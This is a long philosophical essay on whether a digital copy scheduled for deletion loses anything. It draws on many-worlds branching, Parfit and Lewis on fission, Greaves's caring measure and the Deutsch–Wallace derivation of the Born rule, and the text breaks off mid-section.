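# Many-worlds branching, the caring measure and quantum immortality as arguments about deleting copies

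## The argument a copy might give, and the terms needed to judge it

Philosophers of personal identity have long used imaginary duplicates to ask what a person has at stake in going on living. If a mind could run as software, anyone with the right hardware could copy it, run the copy for a while and then delete it, and it is unclear what, if anything, the copy would lose. The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett, raises a similar puzzle. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and the person who looks at the result divides too. People who accept the interpretation have had to work out how much to care about each of the people they will become, and some have argued that they should expect to survive whatever happens. A digital copy facing deletion could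 use that reasoning to argue that its deletion is no loss.

### A copy's working day

Suppose a digital mind, the original, works as an accountant. At 8 a.m. its employer makes an exact copy of it. At first the two have the same memories, character and plans for the weekend. The copy spends ten hours on a client's tax return and hands over the figures, and at 6 p.m. the employer deletes it. The original, which spent the day on other things, carries on for years afterwards without the copy's memories of those ten hours.

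The following assumptions exclude other problems. The copy knows from the start that it is the copy, and knows when it will be deleted. Deletion is painless, the employer keeps no backup, and the original gains no memories of the copy's day. The original and the copy both have experiences and, on the whole, enjoy their lives.

Late in the afternoon, a colleague asks the copy whether it minds being deleted. The copy answers that there is nothing to mind, because the original is alive, remembers everything the copy remembers from before 8 a.m., and has only missed a day. It compares this to losing an evening to a sedative, which nobody mourns.

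In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), this is the ordinary way of getting work done. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, he compared this to moving old software to a new machine by writing an emulator of the old hardware, which lets the software run without anyone having to understand how it works. An em would argue, get angry and fall in love much as its human source did, and whoever controlled the hardware could copy it, slow it down or erase it.

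Most ems in Hanson's scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task. He calls a copy a "spur" if it starts with the working day and retires or ends by its close. Spurs do most of the work in the em economy. Many of their tasks take about an hour of the em's own time. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but nobody keeps what the spur might have learned from the task. Hanson says ems think of such an ending as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death.

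Hanson is forecasting attitudes, and those attitudes could be widespread and still mistaken. He aims to describe the em world without judging it. The fiercely competitive labour market he describes also suggests why ems might be at ease with spurs whether or not a spur loses anything. Minds that are reluctant to be copied leave few copies, so willing minds soon outnumber them. Hanson is not very sure of the forecast either, and told Fitch that he has struggled with how ems will feel about copies of themselves, because the relation is not much like any that people have now. So the copy needs an argument to support its answer to its colleague, and the most developed arguments about people with several futures come from quantum mechanics.

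### One measurement, two branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, and for most measurements that state does not pick out a single result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), an entry by the physicist Lev Vaidman, describes an experiment with two possible outcomes, A and B, to which standard quantum mechanics gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Before the measurement, the system's state is a sum of an A part and a B part, each multiplied by a number called an amplitude. Amplitudes are in general complex numbers, but here we can use √(1/3) and √(2/3), about 0.58 and 0.82.

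The Schrödinger equation, the law by which quantum states change, acts on each part of a sum separately. A reliable device shows A when the particle is in state A, and B when the particle is in state B. If an experimenter feeds it a particle whose state is a sum of both, the equation yields another sum:

√(1/3) × (particle in A, device shows A) + √(2/3) × (particle in B, device shows B)

An experimenter who reads the device becomes part of the sum too, once as someone who has seen A and once as someone who has seen B. Nobody reports seeing both, so textbooks add a second law, the collapse of the state, under which one part survives the measurement, at random, and the other vanishes. Everett left that law out. If he was right, the sum is a complete description, A and B both occur, and each part describes a branch, one of the nearly independent courses of events into which the quantum state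 divides. Decoherence keeps the branches apart. In this process, the air, the light and everything else nearby come to carry traces of the result, after which no experimenter could in practice make the two parts interfere with each other.

The weight of a branch is the squared size of its amplitude, so the A branch has weight 1/3 and the B branch 2/3. The weights of all branches sum to one. If the experimenter in each branch runs the same experiment again, there are four sequences of results, AA, AB, BA and BB, with weights 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. The total is still one, because when a branch divides, its weight is split among the new branches.

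Weight is different from the number of branches. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003) points out in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that decoherence defines only approximate boundaries between branches, so there is no exact number of them. Drawing the boundaries slightly differently can change the number wildly without changing the total weight of the branches with a given result. Weight is also different from vividness. Vaidman remarks that he would see the same brightness however tiny the weight of the branches in which he exists.

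The Born rule treats branch weights as the probabilities of outcomes. With collapse, a weight of 1/3 for A means there is a one-in-three chance that A happens and B does not. Without collapse, both happen, and an experimenter who knows the full quantum state beforehand seems to have nothing left to be uncertain about, so it is unclear what the 1/3 is a probability of. Greaves answers that it measures how much a rational agent cares about the branch where A happens. She calls the agent's degrees of concern for its future branches the caring measure, and holds that they should match the weights. Vaidman adopts nearly the same principle for behaviour, but by different reasoning.

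Physicists disagree widely about whether the many-worlds interpretation is true. The copy can use the reasoning even if the interpretation is false, because an employer who duplicates a file on an ordinary computer makes two minds within a single branch. But the reasoning about branches must also apply to copies, and whether it does depends on how one describes a person who divides.

### Person-stages and fission

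The phrase "the same person" becomes awkward once people divide, so philosophers often work with smaller units. A person-stage is a person at one moment or over a short stretch of time. A successor of that stage is a later person-stage that continues its memories and character through the right causal links. A stranger who woke up with Napoleon's memories after a lightning strike would not be Napoleon's successor, because the memories would match only by chance. Fission is the division of one person into two or more successors.

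Greaves's example is Alice, who is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down. There are three person-stages: Alice before the measurement, an Alice who sees up and an Alice who sees down. Each later Alice is a successor of the first, with the same causal and psychological ties to her that anyone has to the person they were a minute ago. The two later Alices do not have these ties to each other. In an undivided life, all the stages lie on a single chain and can be called the same person, but Alice's chain forks at the measurement.

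Greaves also gives a rule for talking about the future, under which a person-stage will see something if and only if some later stage that continues it sees that thing. By this rule, Alice will see up and Alice will see down, although no stage of her sees both.

In 1998 the philosopher Simon Saunders considered whether Alice, as she walks towards the device, should expect oblivion, expect to be both later Alices, or expect to be exactly one of them without knowing which. He rejected oblivion because surviving twice can hardly amount to dying, and he rejected being both because the two Alices see different things and do not share a mind. That left the third answer, which involves a kind of uncertainty. Greaves accepts Saunders's facts but denies the uncertainty. She argues that if there is no fact about which later Alice is the single true continuation, Alice has nothing to be ignorant of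 and should expect with certainty to see each result.

Both assume a reductionist view of persons, on which there is no further fact about who is who beyond the physical and psychological facts. Someone who believed in indivisible souls could say that Alice's soul went one way and that the other Alice was a new person with Alice's memories.

The example doesn't depend on quantum mechanics. Greaves notes that Alice could instead undergo an operation that divides her brain and leaves two patients, after which a nurse hands one of them a card reading "spin-up" and the other one reading "spin-down". The accountant's morning has the same structure. The mind running just before 8 a.m. divides, and a moment later one successor is opening the tax return while the other is getting on with its own day.

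### Parfit on what matters in survival

The copy's case also relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. Parfit's main argument for this is a fission case. Surgeons divide a dying man's brain and transplant each half into a different healthy body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most people would say that he had survived, and it would be odd if the success of the other made the outcome as bad as death. Yet he cannot be identical with both patients, because they are two people and he is one, and there is no reason to identify him with one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the man is identical with neither but still has everything that matters in survival.

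The man has kept a relation with two parts, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links, so a woman of eighty may be continuous with the girl she was at eight, even if she has forgotten almost everything from that age. Greaves builds on this account, arguing that caring about one's own future has only ever meant caring about appropriately connected later stages, whether or not people realised it, and so someone about to divide has reason to care about every successor.

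David Lewis, another philosopher, agreed that this relation matters and suggested measuring it on a scale from 0 to 1, with cases such as fading memory, brainwashing and fission between the extremes. He rejected the claim that the relation can hold without identity. In his view, two people were present before the operation, sharing all their stages up to that point, and each of them goes on living. This disagreement matters less for the copy than it might seem, since on either view a person who is about to divide has something to look forward to in both resulting lives.

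Parfit's claim means that a colleague cannot dismiss the copy's argument simply by replying that the copy and the original are different people and that the original's survival therefore doesn't matter to the copy. The colleague has to ask whether the relation that matters holds between them, and from which stage to which. The link between Parfit's cases and quantum branching is also disputed. Vaidman cites Parfit in support of his account of branching, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry records a 2024 challenge by Quirke to any direct analogy between Parfit's divisions and the division of an experimenter in a quantum measurement.

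### Three arguments for indifference

"The original lives on" can stand for at least three lines of thought, and they have different weak points.

Argument A is about concern for all of one's futures:

- A1. An agent should care about how its futures go taken together, so that good in one can make up for a loss in another.
- A2. The original, living on after 6 p.m., is one of the copy's futures.
- A3. The original's life after 6 p.m. is as long and as good as it would have been without the copying.
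- A4. So the copy's ending takes little or nothing from what the copy should care about.

The first premise has respectable support, since on Greaves's fission account an agent should weigh the interests of all its successors against one another. A3 is true by stipulation, which leaves A2 to test. Under A2, the original's life counts as the copy's future, even though the two lives have run separately since 8 a.m. A successor has to carry forward an earlier stage's memories and character through the right causal links, but by the time the colleague asks the question, the copy has nearly ten hours of memories that the original has never had.

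Argument B is about how much the copy's own share amounts to:

- B1. An agent should care about each future branch in proportion to its weight, and so very little about branches of very low weight.
- B2. A copy that runs for ten hours, beside an original with decades ahead of it, is like a branch of very low weight.
- B3. So the copy's ending deserves very little concern.

B2 is the premise that needs testing, because B1 is a claim about squared amplitudes, and the copy has so far pointed only to its short life, its low price and the fact that its employer may make another tomorrow. If the original has forty more years to run, the copy's ten hours are about one part in 35,000 of that time, a fraction that is easy to mistake for a quantum weight. To support B2, the copy would have to show either that one of these facts can fill the role that weight has in B1, or that its quantum weight really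 is low. Unlike A, this argument does not need the original to be the copy's future, so it would apply just as well to a copy that felt no tie to the original.

Argument C concerns what the copy should expect to happen to it:

- C1. Nobody ever finds themselves dead, because only a survivor can find out how things went.
- C2. So an agent with several futures, some of which end, should expect to find itself in one that goes on.
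- C3. The copy and the original are two such futures, and at 6 p.m. the copy's ends while the original's goes on.
- C4. So the copy should expect to go on as the original.

This argument applies the reasoning behind quantum immortality, with a deleted copy in place of a fatal branch. Quantum immortality is the claim that in a many-worlds universe one should always expect to find oneself surviving. C1 is close to a truism. C2 is the premise to test, because it moves from what a survivor will observe to what someone should expect beforehand, when it is still open whether they will survive. C3 relies on A2 again, because it counts the original among the copy's futures. If C worked, it would offer the copy more than A or B, which would at best show that the copy has little to regret. C would show that the copy, at one minute to six, can look forward to the original's evening.

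## Check who is asking, and whether the original is that person's future

Arguments A and C both count the original among the copy's futures. Whether that is right depends on which person-stage is asking, so it helps to draw the day as a tree, with time running from left to right:

```
                     ┌── original, 8:01 a.m. ─── original, 6 p.m. ─── original, next day ...
mind at 7:59 a.m. ───┤
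                     └── copy, 8:01 a.m. ─────── copy, 6 p.m. (deletion)
```

Each entry in the diagram is a person-stage, and lines join it to the stages that continue it. A stage's successors are all the stages that can be reached from it by following the lines rightwards. Everyone else in the diagram is a successor of the mind at 7:59, but the copy at 6 p.m. has no successors. The copy and the original are siblings, because the only route from one to the other goes back to 7:59 and then forward along the other line.

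*Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) quotes a similar picture from Everett, who compared an observer to an intelligent amoeba with a good memory. The amoeba keeps splitting into amoebas that all have the parent's memories. Each new amoeba can remember being the parent, but it can't remember being its twin and won't later become its twin.

Under Greaves's rule, a stage's future is whatever its successors see. So "I will be alive tomorrow" is true when the mind thinks it at 7:59 and false when the copy thinks it at one minute to six. The copy remembers reaching this conclusion and that it was correct at the time, so it might keep relying on it all day.

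The copy would also be wrong to conclude that it is the original because it was the mind at 7:59 and that mind is now the original. That inference works for ordinary identity (if a is b and b is c, then a is c), but not for the relation that makes stages into one person over time, as Greaves shows with her two later Alices. Likewise, the original and the copy can each be a later stage of the 7:59 mind without being the same person as each other.

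There is one technical way to resist this. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that Parfit's own definitions make the relation that matters hold across branches as well as along them, which it calls "interbranch survival". This might happen if a chain of psychological links may double back in time. The copy and the original both remember 7:59, so a chain runs from one to the other through that moment. But the paper presents the result as part of a dilemma for Parfit, and on one horn his relation no longer captures what people ordinarily mean by survival. The copy would have to claim that it survives as someone who has been sitting in the next office all day. Requiring the chain to run in one direction avoids this result, and in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* Parfit himself treated the two later people in a fission case as lacking the relation to each other.

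### What to expect before the copying and after it

At 7:59 the mind knows the whole schedule: one successor will do a tax return and face deletion at 6 p.m., and the other will carry on. What should the mind expect to happen to it?

In *Time, Quantum Mechanics, and Probability*, Saunders (1998) defended his answer for Alice, "just one of them", against the philosopher Barry Loewer. Loewer had argued that someone in her position could not sensibly have a degree of belief of 1/2 in seeing spin-up. He thought it should be 0 if she will not exist afterwards, or 1 for each of spin-up and spin-down if she will be everyone who comes out of the experiment.

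In his reply to Loewer, Saunders used a case about inheritance, which he was happy to apply to artificial life. A man divides into two people, and the law gives his property to whichever of them wakes first. Should he expect to keep it? As with Alice, he shouldn't expect oblivion or expect to become both people. Because the division is symmetric, he has no reason to favour either successor. Saunders concluded that the man should expect to become one or the other, with equal likelihood. Afterwards one successor finds that he still has the property and the other finds that he doesn't. Both remember wondering, and both will say they have learnt how things turned out.

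On this view, the accountant at 7:59 should consider itself equally likely to end up as the one at the desk at 6 p.m. or the one that goes home.

Greaves accepts the answer that Loewer treated as absurd, that one should expect each outcome with certainty. She argues that if someone asks where an electron is when it has no definite position, we should reject the question rather than be unsure of the answer. "Which one will I be?" is a bad question in the same way, because it presupposes a single successor. So the mind at 7:59 should be certain that it will face deletion at 6 p.m. and also certain that it will be alive the next day. For Greaves, the remaining question is how much the mind should care about each prospect, which her caring measure represents.

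Philosophers have gone back and forth on whether uncertainty makes sense when every outcome occurs. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, thought that Saunders had essentially solved this problem. Wallace's unpublished *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005) presented the two attitudes without choosing between them. The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in her *Addendum to How to Combine Chance and Determinism*, conceded that in a literally branching world there is nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement.

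Saunders has since added weaker claims to his original one. In *The Everett Interpretation*, Saunders (2021) offers three ways in which someone facing a division might count as uncertain. If a person is a whole history stretching into the future, she may not know which history is hers. If she closes her eyes during the measurement, there will briefly be two observers afterwards, neither of whom knows which result is in front of her. And even if she knows everything relevant, she may be unable to act as people do when they know what is coming. Much of what people do prepares them for one future at the expense of others, like packing only summer clothes. Someone with several futures can't do that without leaving some of her successors unprepared, so she has to hedge, as people do when they buy insurance.

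The last idea suits the accountant well. At 7:59 it might be deciding whether to start a long novel or a short story, and both successors will inherit the decision. The novel would be a waste for the successor with ten hours, and the short story might be a poor choice for the one with forty years.

By late afternoon, the copy knows which history it is in and has only one event to prepare for, so it can choose the short story without leaving anyone else unprepared. If we ask Saunders's question again at 6 p.m., the right answer is oblivion. He rejected that answer for Alice because she had two successors, but the copy now has none. Greaves's rule gives the same result, because no later stage continues the copy. Their dispute concerns only the morning, and neither account gives the copy any reason to expect the original's evening. That removes A2 and also C3, which requires the original to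 be a future of the copy, not just of the mind at 7:59.

### If there were two people all along

David Lewis's view seems to give the copy a better chance. He discussed a case much like the accountant's and thought that the person who dies soon after the division gets what he wanted.

Lewis thought of a person as a collection of stages that all have the relation that matters to one another, and to which no further stage can be added without breaking that condition. In a fission case there are two such collections, and they overlap. Tappenden, in *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction*, repeats Lewis's comparison with two American roads, the Chester A. Arthur Parkway and Route 137, which share the same strip of tarmac for a while but are still two roads. Call the two people in the accountant's case Short and Long. Both include every stage up to 8 a.m. Short also includes the copy's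 ten hours, and Long includes the original's life from then on. At 7:59 they share a single stage, so an employer counting people would count one.

Parfit objected that this made nonsense of Short's wish to survive. At 7:59 Short's present stage has the relation that matters to stages decades later, but these are stages of Long. "Isn't this the wrong person?" he asked. He also thought it odd to say that an apparently ordinary person is really two people because of something that will happen later, and compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

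Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that Short could not have had the wish Parfit attributed to him. The stage Short and Long share does the thinking for both, so it can't have one desire on behalf of Short and another on behalf of Long. "Let me survive" does not pick out either of them, so the nearest they can get is a desire about both. That desire could be weak, "let at least one of us survive", or strong, "let all of us survive". The weak desire is satisfied if Long lives on. Lewis argued that the weak desire must be the one that counts, because Short and Long have the same desires at this point. If both had the strong desire and it were what mattered, Long would also lack what matters in survival, despite living for many more years.

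He supported this with an insurance scheme from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who would find this fairly satisfactory, or whose only misgiving would be about the new body, mostly has the weak desire.

I think many people would find it satisfactory when they bought it, which is also when Lewis assesses it.

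At that moment, the stage making the decision still belongs to both the person who will die in the accident and the person who will wake up in the new body. *Lewis* (2001), a set of NYU course notes, defends Lewis on the related ground that two people who share a stage are psychologically exactly alike at that time, so one can't have what matters in survival while the other lacks it.

Both of these reasons stop applying at 8 a.m. The copy's stage at 6 p.m. belongs to Short alone. Its thoughts are no longer Long's, and the two now differ in what they remember and what they want from the evening. When the copy thinks "let me survive", "me" refers to Short, who will not survive. So Lewis gives the mind at 7:59 a good reason to be relaxed about the copying, since at least one of the people it belongs to will live on, but he does not give the copy that reason at 6 p.m.

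Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, adapted Lewis's view in a way that is even less helpful to the copy. They wanted speakers to be uncertain about the outcome before a division, so they proposed that Short and Long each have their own thoughts from the start, even while they share a brain. At 7:59 Short can then wonder whether it is Short or Long. Tappenden (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, questioned a central assumption of the proposal. He later argued that before the division neither person could refer to his own body as opposed to the other's, because they share one. Saunders and Wallace replied that we should interpret speakers charitably, and so treat what sounds like one false statement as two true ones. If they are right, the copy learns after 8 a.m. that it was Short all along, so the original's later life was never its future, even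 before the division.

The stage view avoids doubling the people. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which associates the view with the philosopher Theodore Sider, "I" refers to the stage that is speaking, and "I will live on" is true if a suitably related later stage lives on. The mind at 7:59 can truthfully think both that it will live on and that it will face deletion. The copy at 6 p.m. is a different stage, which can truthfully think that it was the mind at 7:59 but has no later stage to make "I will live on" true. Parfit would not call the mind at 7:59 identical with either successor, but on his view, as on the others, the copy at 6 p.m. has no successor.

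### A copy that has not yet learnt which one it is

So far the copy has known from the start that it is the copy. Suppose instead that the employer makes nine copies, and that the original and the copies all wake at 8 a.m. in identical virtual rooms. Each room has a blank screen that will show "original" or "copy" at 8:05. The employer will delete all nine copies at 6 p.m. All ten know this plan, but until 8:05 none of them knows whether it is the original or a copy.

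This is self-locating uncertainty, and it is much less controversial than uncertainty before the copying. Greaves accepts that an Alice who has divided but not yet looked at the device can be ignorant of which Alice she is, because she already is one or the other. Saunders's observer with her eyes closed is in the same situation.

If each mind gives equal credence to being any of the ten, it should be 90 per cent confident that it is one of those the employer will delete. This assumes a principle of indifference, on which people who have exactly the same evidence about who they are should each divide their confidence equally among all the people they might be. Someone who believed that a soul stayed with the original file, and that only a mind with a soul could wonder about anything, would reject the equal division. On the reductionist view that Saunders and Greaves share, no such extra fact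 favours one of the ten over the others.

In the quantum case, Tappenden points out, the principle can contradict the Born rule. Suppose an experimenter divides into one person who will see A and another who will see B. Under indifference, each should give A a credence of one half before looking, even if the branch weights are 1/3 and 2/3. Many-worlds theorists who rely on this kind of uncertainty therefore need an argument for overruling indifference. The ten minds in their rooms are all in the same branch, so they have no difference in branch weight that could justify overruling it.

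Equal credence gives each of the ten minds a 10 per cent chance of being the original. Suppose each can buy a £2 ticket that pays £10 to a cause of its choice if the mind is the original. A 10 per cent chance of £10 is worth £1, so each mind should refuse. If all ten bought tickets, they would spend £20 and the total payout would be £10.

The philosopher David Albert objected that this kind of uncertainty comes too late to guide anyone who has to decide before dividing. Tappenden answers that people can act now to avoid regret later. If the mind at 7:59 knows that each of its successors would want to have refused the ticket, it has a reason to refuse on their behalf. Greaves agrees that this reasoning works but thinks it obscures the real reason, which is that the mind cares about all its successors.

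None of this gives a copy a one-in-ten share in the original's future. Before 8:05 a mind may reasonably hope that it is the original. If the screen then shows "copy", its credence in living past 6 p.m. falls from 10 per cent to zero. Its hope during those five minutes was about which mind it already was, and it was a copy throughout.

### Dying people with surviving siblings

If the copy still insists that a sibling's life can substitute for its own, we can test that claim on a case that has nothing to do with copying. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit in a car's brake controller, which happens in branches with a total weight of one in a million. The brakes fail and the car hits a woman crossing the road. In branches with almost all of the remaining weight, the car stops and she reaches the pavement. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, the woman lying in the road has siblings who split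 off from her a few seconds ago and are walking away unhurt.

She could apply argument A to herself, with her siblings on the pavement in place of the original. Their lives will be as long and as good as hers would have been without the accident, so by that argument she has little or no reason to mind dying. In a many-worlds universe, nearly anyone who is dying could make a similar argument, and a murderer could make it on a victim's behalf.

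Few people would accept this, even among those who think the siblings are real. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports an example from the physicist Sean Carroll, a leading defender of the many-worlds interpretation, in which someone makes an even bet, loses a dollar in one branch and wins a million in another. The loser has little reason to be happy about the million, because after the split the two are different people, and one person's gain does not make up for the other's loss. For the same reason, Carroll thinks survival in other branches does not make up for the deaths.

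People can use this test without believing in many worlds. If a physicist convinced the woman that the interpretation was true, should she stop minding her death? Anyone who thinks she shouldn't has rejected the principle that the copy needs. The copy could say that she should, but it would then be defending indifference to almost every death in a many-worlds universe, and most people would take that as a reason to doubt its argument.

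A better response is to look for a difference between the copy and the woman. The copy might point out that it split from the original only this morning. But the woman split from her nearest siblings perhaps two seconds ago, and ten hours is 18,000 times as long. If a recent split made death harmless, her death would be the more harmless of the two. The time since the split does affect how much experience disappears without anyone else having had it, which is ten hours for the copy and two seconds for the woman. This may change the size of one part of the loss, and it matters when comparing deletion with a pill that erases a day's memories. But a recent split does not make a sibling a successor. Even if the employer deleted the copy five seconds after making it, the original would still not be the copy's future.

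The copy could appeal instead to how alike the two of them are. Parfit noted that psychological connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over a life as people forget things and change their plans, so he thought it could be rational to care less about one's distant future. At 6 p.m. the original probably has more of the copy's memories and ambitions than the copy itself would have had after another forty years. If the copy wants to preserve that likeness, the original may do so better than the copy's own old age would have.

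That is a fair point about likeness, but connectedness also depends on carrying out earlier intentions. If the copy decides at 5 p.m. to apologise to a colleague, the original will not act on that decision, and if it apologises anyway, it will do so for its own reasons. The two are alike because they came from the same mind at 7:59, just as identical twins came from the same egg. Likeness, like recency, also favours the woman, because a sibling who split off two seconds ago has every memory she has except the accident.

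The two cases do differ in who can carry on their projects. The original lives in the same world as the copy, so it can finish the book they both began, look after the people they both love and keep the promises they made before 8 a.m. The woman's siblings can do these things only in their own branches. In her branch, her children have lost their mother, and decoherence prevents her siblings from ever helping them.

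So the copy has a consolation that the woman lacks, and it could be a large one for a mind that cares more about its work and its friends than about its own experiences. People can reasonably care about what happens after they die, and the philosopher David Papineau gives the example of worrying about his garden. But a gardener who leaves the garden to a careful neighbour still dies, and won't experience the summers the neighbour spends there. The consolation also covers only what the copy cared about before 8 a.m. If the copy noticed at noon that the client had been overpaying tax for years, and wants that put right, the original won't know about it unless the copy leaves a note.

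## Work out what the caring measure requires and what supports it

Argument B starts from the claim that an agent should care about each future branch in proportion to its weight. Greaves defended that claim most fully in the early literature, as part of an answer to a problem about probability in physics. How far a copy can rely on the claim depends on what it requires people to do and why anyone should accept it.

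### Why many-worlds theorists needed a guide to action

Someone who believes that quantum states collapse can use the Born rule to work out the probability of each outcome and give each one that much weight in her decisions. If she comes to accept the many-worlds interpretation, she loses this guide, because every outcome will happen. Philosophers who disliked puzzles about divided brains could dismiss them on the grounds that nobody can perform the operation. As Greaves points out, a many-worlds believer can't do the same, because she thinks she is dividing all the time. She can't put off the question either, since doing nothing is also a choice with consequences for her successors.

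In Greaves's example, someone decides whether to sign a form before an experimenter measures a particle's spin. If she signs, the experimenter will force-feed olives, which she hates, to the successor who sees spin-up and give chocolate to the successor who sees spin-down. If she doesn't sign, neither successor gets any food. She knows everything that will happen in either case, but not whether a treat for one successor is worth a nasty meal for the other. Parfit's account of survival gives her a reason to care about both of them, but no way to weigh one against the other.

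Treating the weights as meaningless would also undermine the evidence for quantum mechanics. Physicists accept the theory because it gave a high probability to results like the ones they recorded. If every outcome occurs and the weights mean nothing, the theory predicts only that every possible run of results turns up in some branch. No laboratory record could then count against the theory, so none could support it.

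Greaves proposes to solve both problems with one principle, that a rational agent cares about her successors in proportion to their relative branch weights. Betting connects this principle to evidence. Ordinarily, a person's degree of belief in an outcome fixes the odds at which she will bet on it. A many-worlds believer also has odds at which she will bet on spin-up, but hers reflect how much she cares about each successor, because the bet enriches one at the other's expense. According to a well-known argument, if people revise their beliefs in the wrong way after seeing a result, a bookmaker can sell them a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. Greaves argues that the same bookmaker could make a many-worlds believer who does this lose money in every branch. She admits that the argument has no force against someone who treats experimental results as irrelevant and never changes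 her mind about the theory.

### How Deutsch and Wallace tried to derive the Born rule

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to prove that any rational agent in a many-worlds universe must act as if the Born rule were true. Wallace later spelled out assumptions that Deutsch had left unstated. If their proof works, the principle about caring needs no further defence.

The proof uses decision theory. The version Greaves describes starts from a person's preferences among options, not from probabilities, and requires those preferences to meet certain conditions. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and nobody should turn down an option that does better in every possible state of the world. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that a person who meets a full set of such conditions behaves as if she assigned a probability to each state of the world and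 a utility, a number for how good it is, to each consequence, and then picked the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its consequences, each multiplied by the probability of that consequence.

Savage's conditions allow two people with the same evidence to give widely different probabilities to rain tomorrow without either being irrational. Deutsch and Wallace concluded that quantum measurements don't allow such disagreement, and the olives case can show how they reached that conclusion. Greaves supposes only that the three consequences are equally spaced in utility, so we can set olives at 0, no food at 0.5 and chocolate at 1.

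Suppose first that spin-up and spin-down have equal weights. If the experimenter swapped the foods, there would still be one branch with olives and one with chocolate, each of weight 1/2. So it shouldn't matter to the person which result brings which food, and by a symmetry argument, signing the form is then worth the average value of the two foods, which is 0.5. The same reasoning extends to any number of branches of equal weight, so with four chocolate branches and one olive branch, signing is worth 4/5.

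Now suppose the weights are unequal, 4/5 for spin-down and 1/5 for spin-up. The experimenter can measure the spin indirectly, by linking the particle to a second system that has five possible readings. The link spreads the spin-down part of the state over readings 1 to 4 and ties the spin-up part to reading 5:

√(1/5) × (down, reading 1) + √(1/5) × (down, reading 2) + √(1/5) × (down, reading 3) + √(1/5) × (down, reading 4) + √(1/5) × (up, reading 5)

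Each term has a weight of 1/5, so the five readings count equally. Four of them bring chocolate, so signing is worth 0.8. Looking at the second system is one way of measuring the particle's spin. If the method of measurement makes no difference, signing must also be worth 0.8 when the experimenter measures the particle directly, without the second system, and this is the value the Born rule gives. Further steps cover weights that are not fractions and measurements with more than two results.

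The proof needs two assumptions besides the usual conditions on preferences. The first, which Wallace calls Physicality, is that preferences are about physical situations, so a rational agent can't prefer one of two mathematical descriptions of the same situation. Greaves thinks this is obviously right. The second, Measurement Neutrality, is that a rational agent is indifferent between two bets with the same quantum state, measured quantity and payoffs, however the apparatus works. The step from the indirect measurement to the direct one depends on this second assumption.

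### Caring about successors instead of being unsure

Savage designed his theory for people who don't know what will happen. At the time, Wallace thought many-worlds believers could use it because they were uncertain before a measurement, in the sense that Saunders had defended. Greaves denied this uncertainty, so she needed another reason for applying the theory.

She answers that uncertainty was never essential. An agent about to divide considers the interests of every successor because all of them will be real, just as an agent with one unknown future considers the interests of every possible successor because any of them might be the real one. The mathematics is the same, except that an option now assigns a consequence to each kind of branch instead of to each way the world might turn out. The numbers that used to be probabilities become the agent's caring measure.

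Saunders has since drawn much the same contrast in *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability*. He argues that with a single world, people have reason to plan for a scenario only if they are uncertain about it, since there is no point in planning for something they know won't happen. With many worlds, they have to plan for every scenario because they know all of them will happen.

David Lewis had called mental continuity and connectedness the "R-relation". Greaves uses "R*-relation" for what the caring measure measures, which is whatever matters in survival and in caring for the future. She introduces the term as a placeholder to avoid assuming that only mental continuity matters, and then argues that other things matter too. The successor who eats the olives and the successor who eats the chocolate remember signing the form equally well and have the same character, so they have equal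 mental continuity with the signer. But if their weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the R*-relation to the signer is four times as strong for the one who eats the chocolate. So if Greaves is right, a successor's weight is part of what makes it matter to the person who is about to divide, alongside its memories and character.

With the utilities above, signing the form is worth the chocolate branch's weight times 1 plus the olive branch's weight times 0, which is just the chocolate branch's weight. Not signing is worth 0.5 whatever the weights, because both successors go without food. She should therefore sign if the chocolate branch weighs more than 0.5 (say, 0.8) and refuse if it weighs less (say, 0.3). At exactly 0.5 it makes no difference.

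By signing at 0.8, she accepts that one successor will have a thoroughly unpleasant meal so that the other can have chocolate. The olives don't taste any milder in the lighter branch, and if eating them is bad enough, she should refuse to sign even though that branch is light. For example, if she is badly allergic to olives, so that eating them has a utility of −3, signing at the same weights is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 she gets by not signing. Saunders makes a similar point about rare disasters. The branches where they strike still exist, so it makes sense to send compensation to the people in them, which is what buying insurance does.

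The word "relative" in Greaves's principle means that the measure belongs to a particular person-stage and covers that stage's own successors. Suppose the woman who has just eaten the olives, whose branch has a weight of 0.2, is about to divide again into two branches of equal weight. Each will have a tenth of the signer's weight, but she should give half of her concern to each. The principle doesn't require her to care less about her future just because her own branch has a low weight.

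### The agent who cares equally about every successor

Greaves shows that Measurement Neutrality rules out a policy many people would find attractive, which she calls Egalitarianism. This is the policy of caring equally about each of one's successors, since all of them are equally real. Measurement Neutrality therefore needs a defence, even though it seems silly to care how a device makes a measurement as long as it works.

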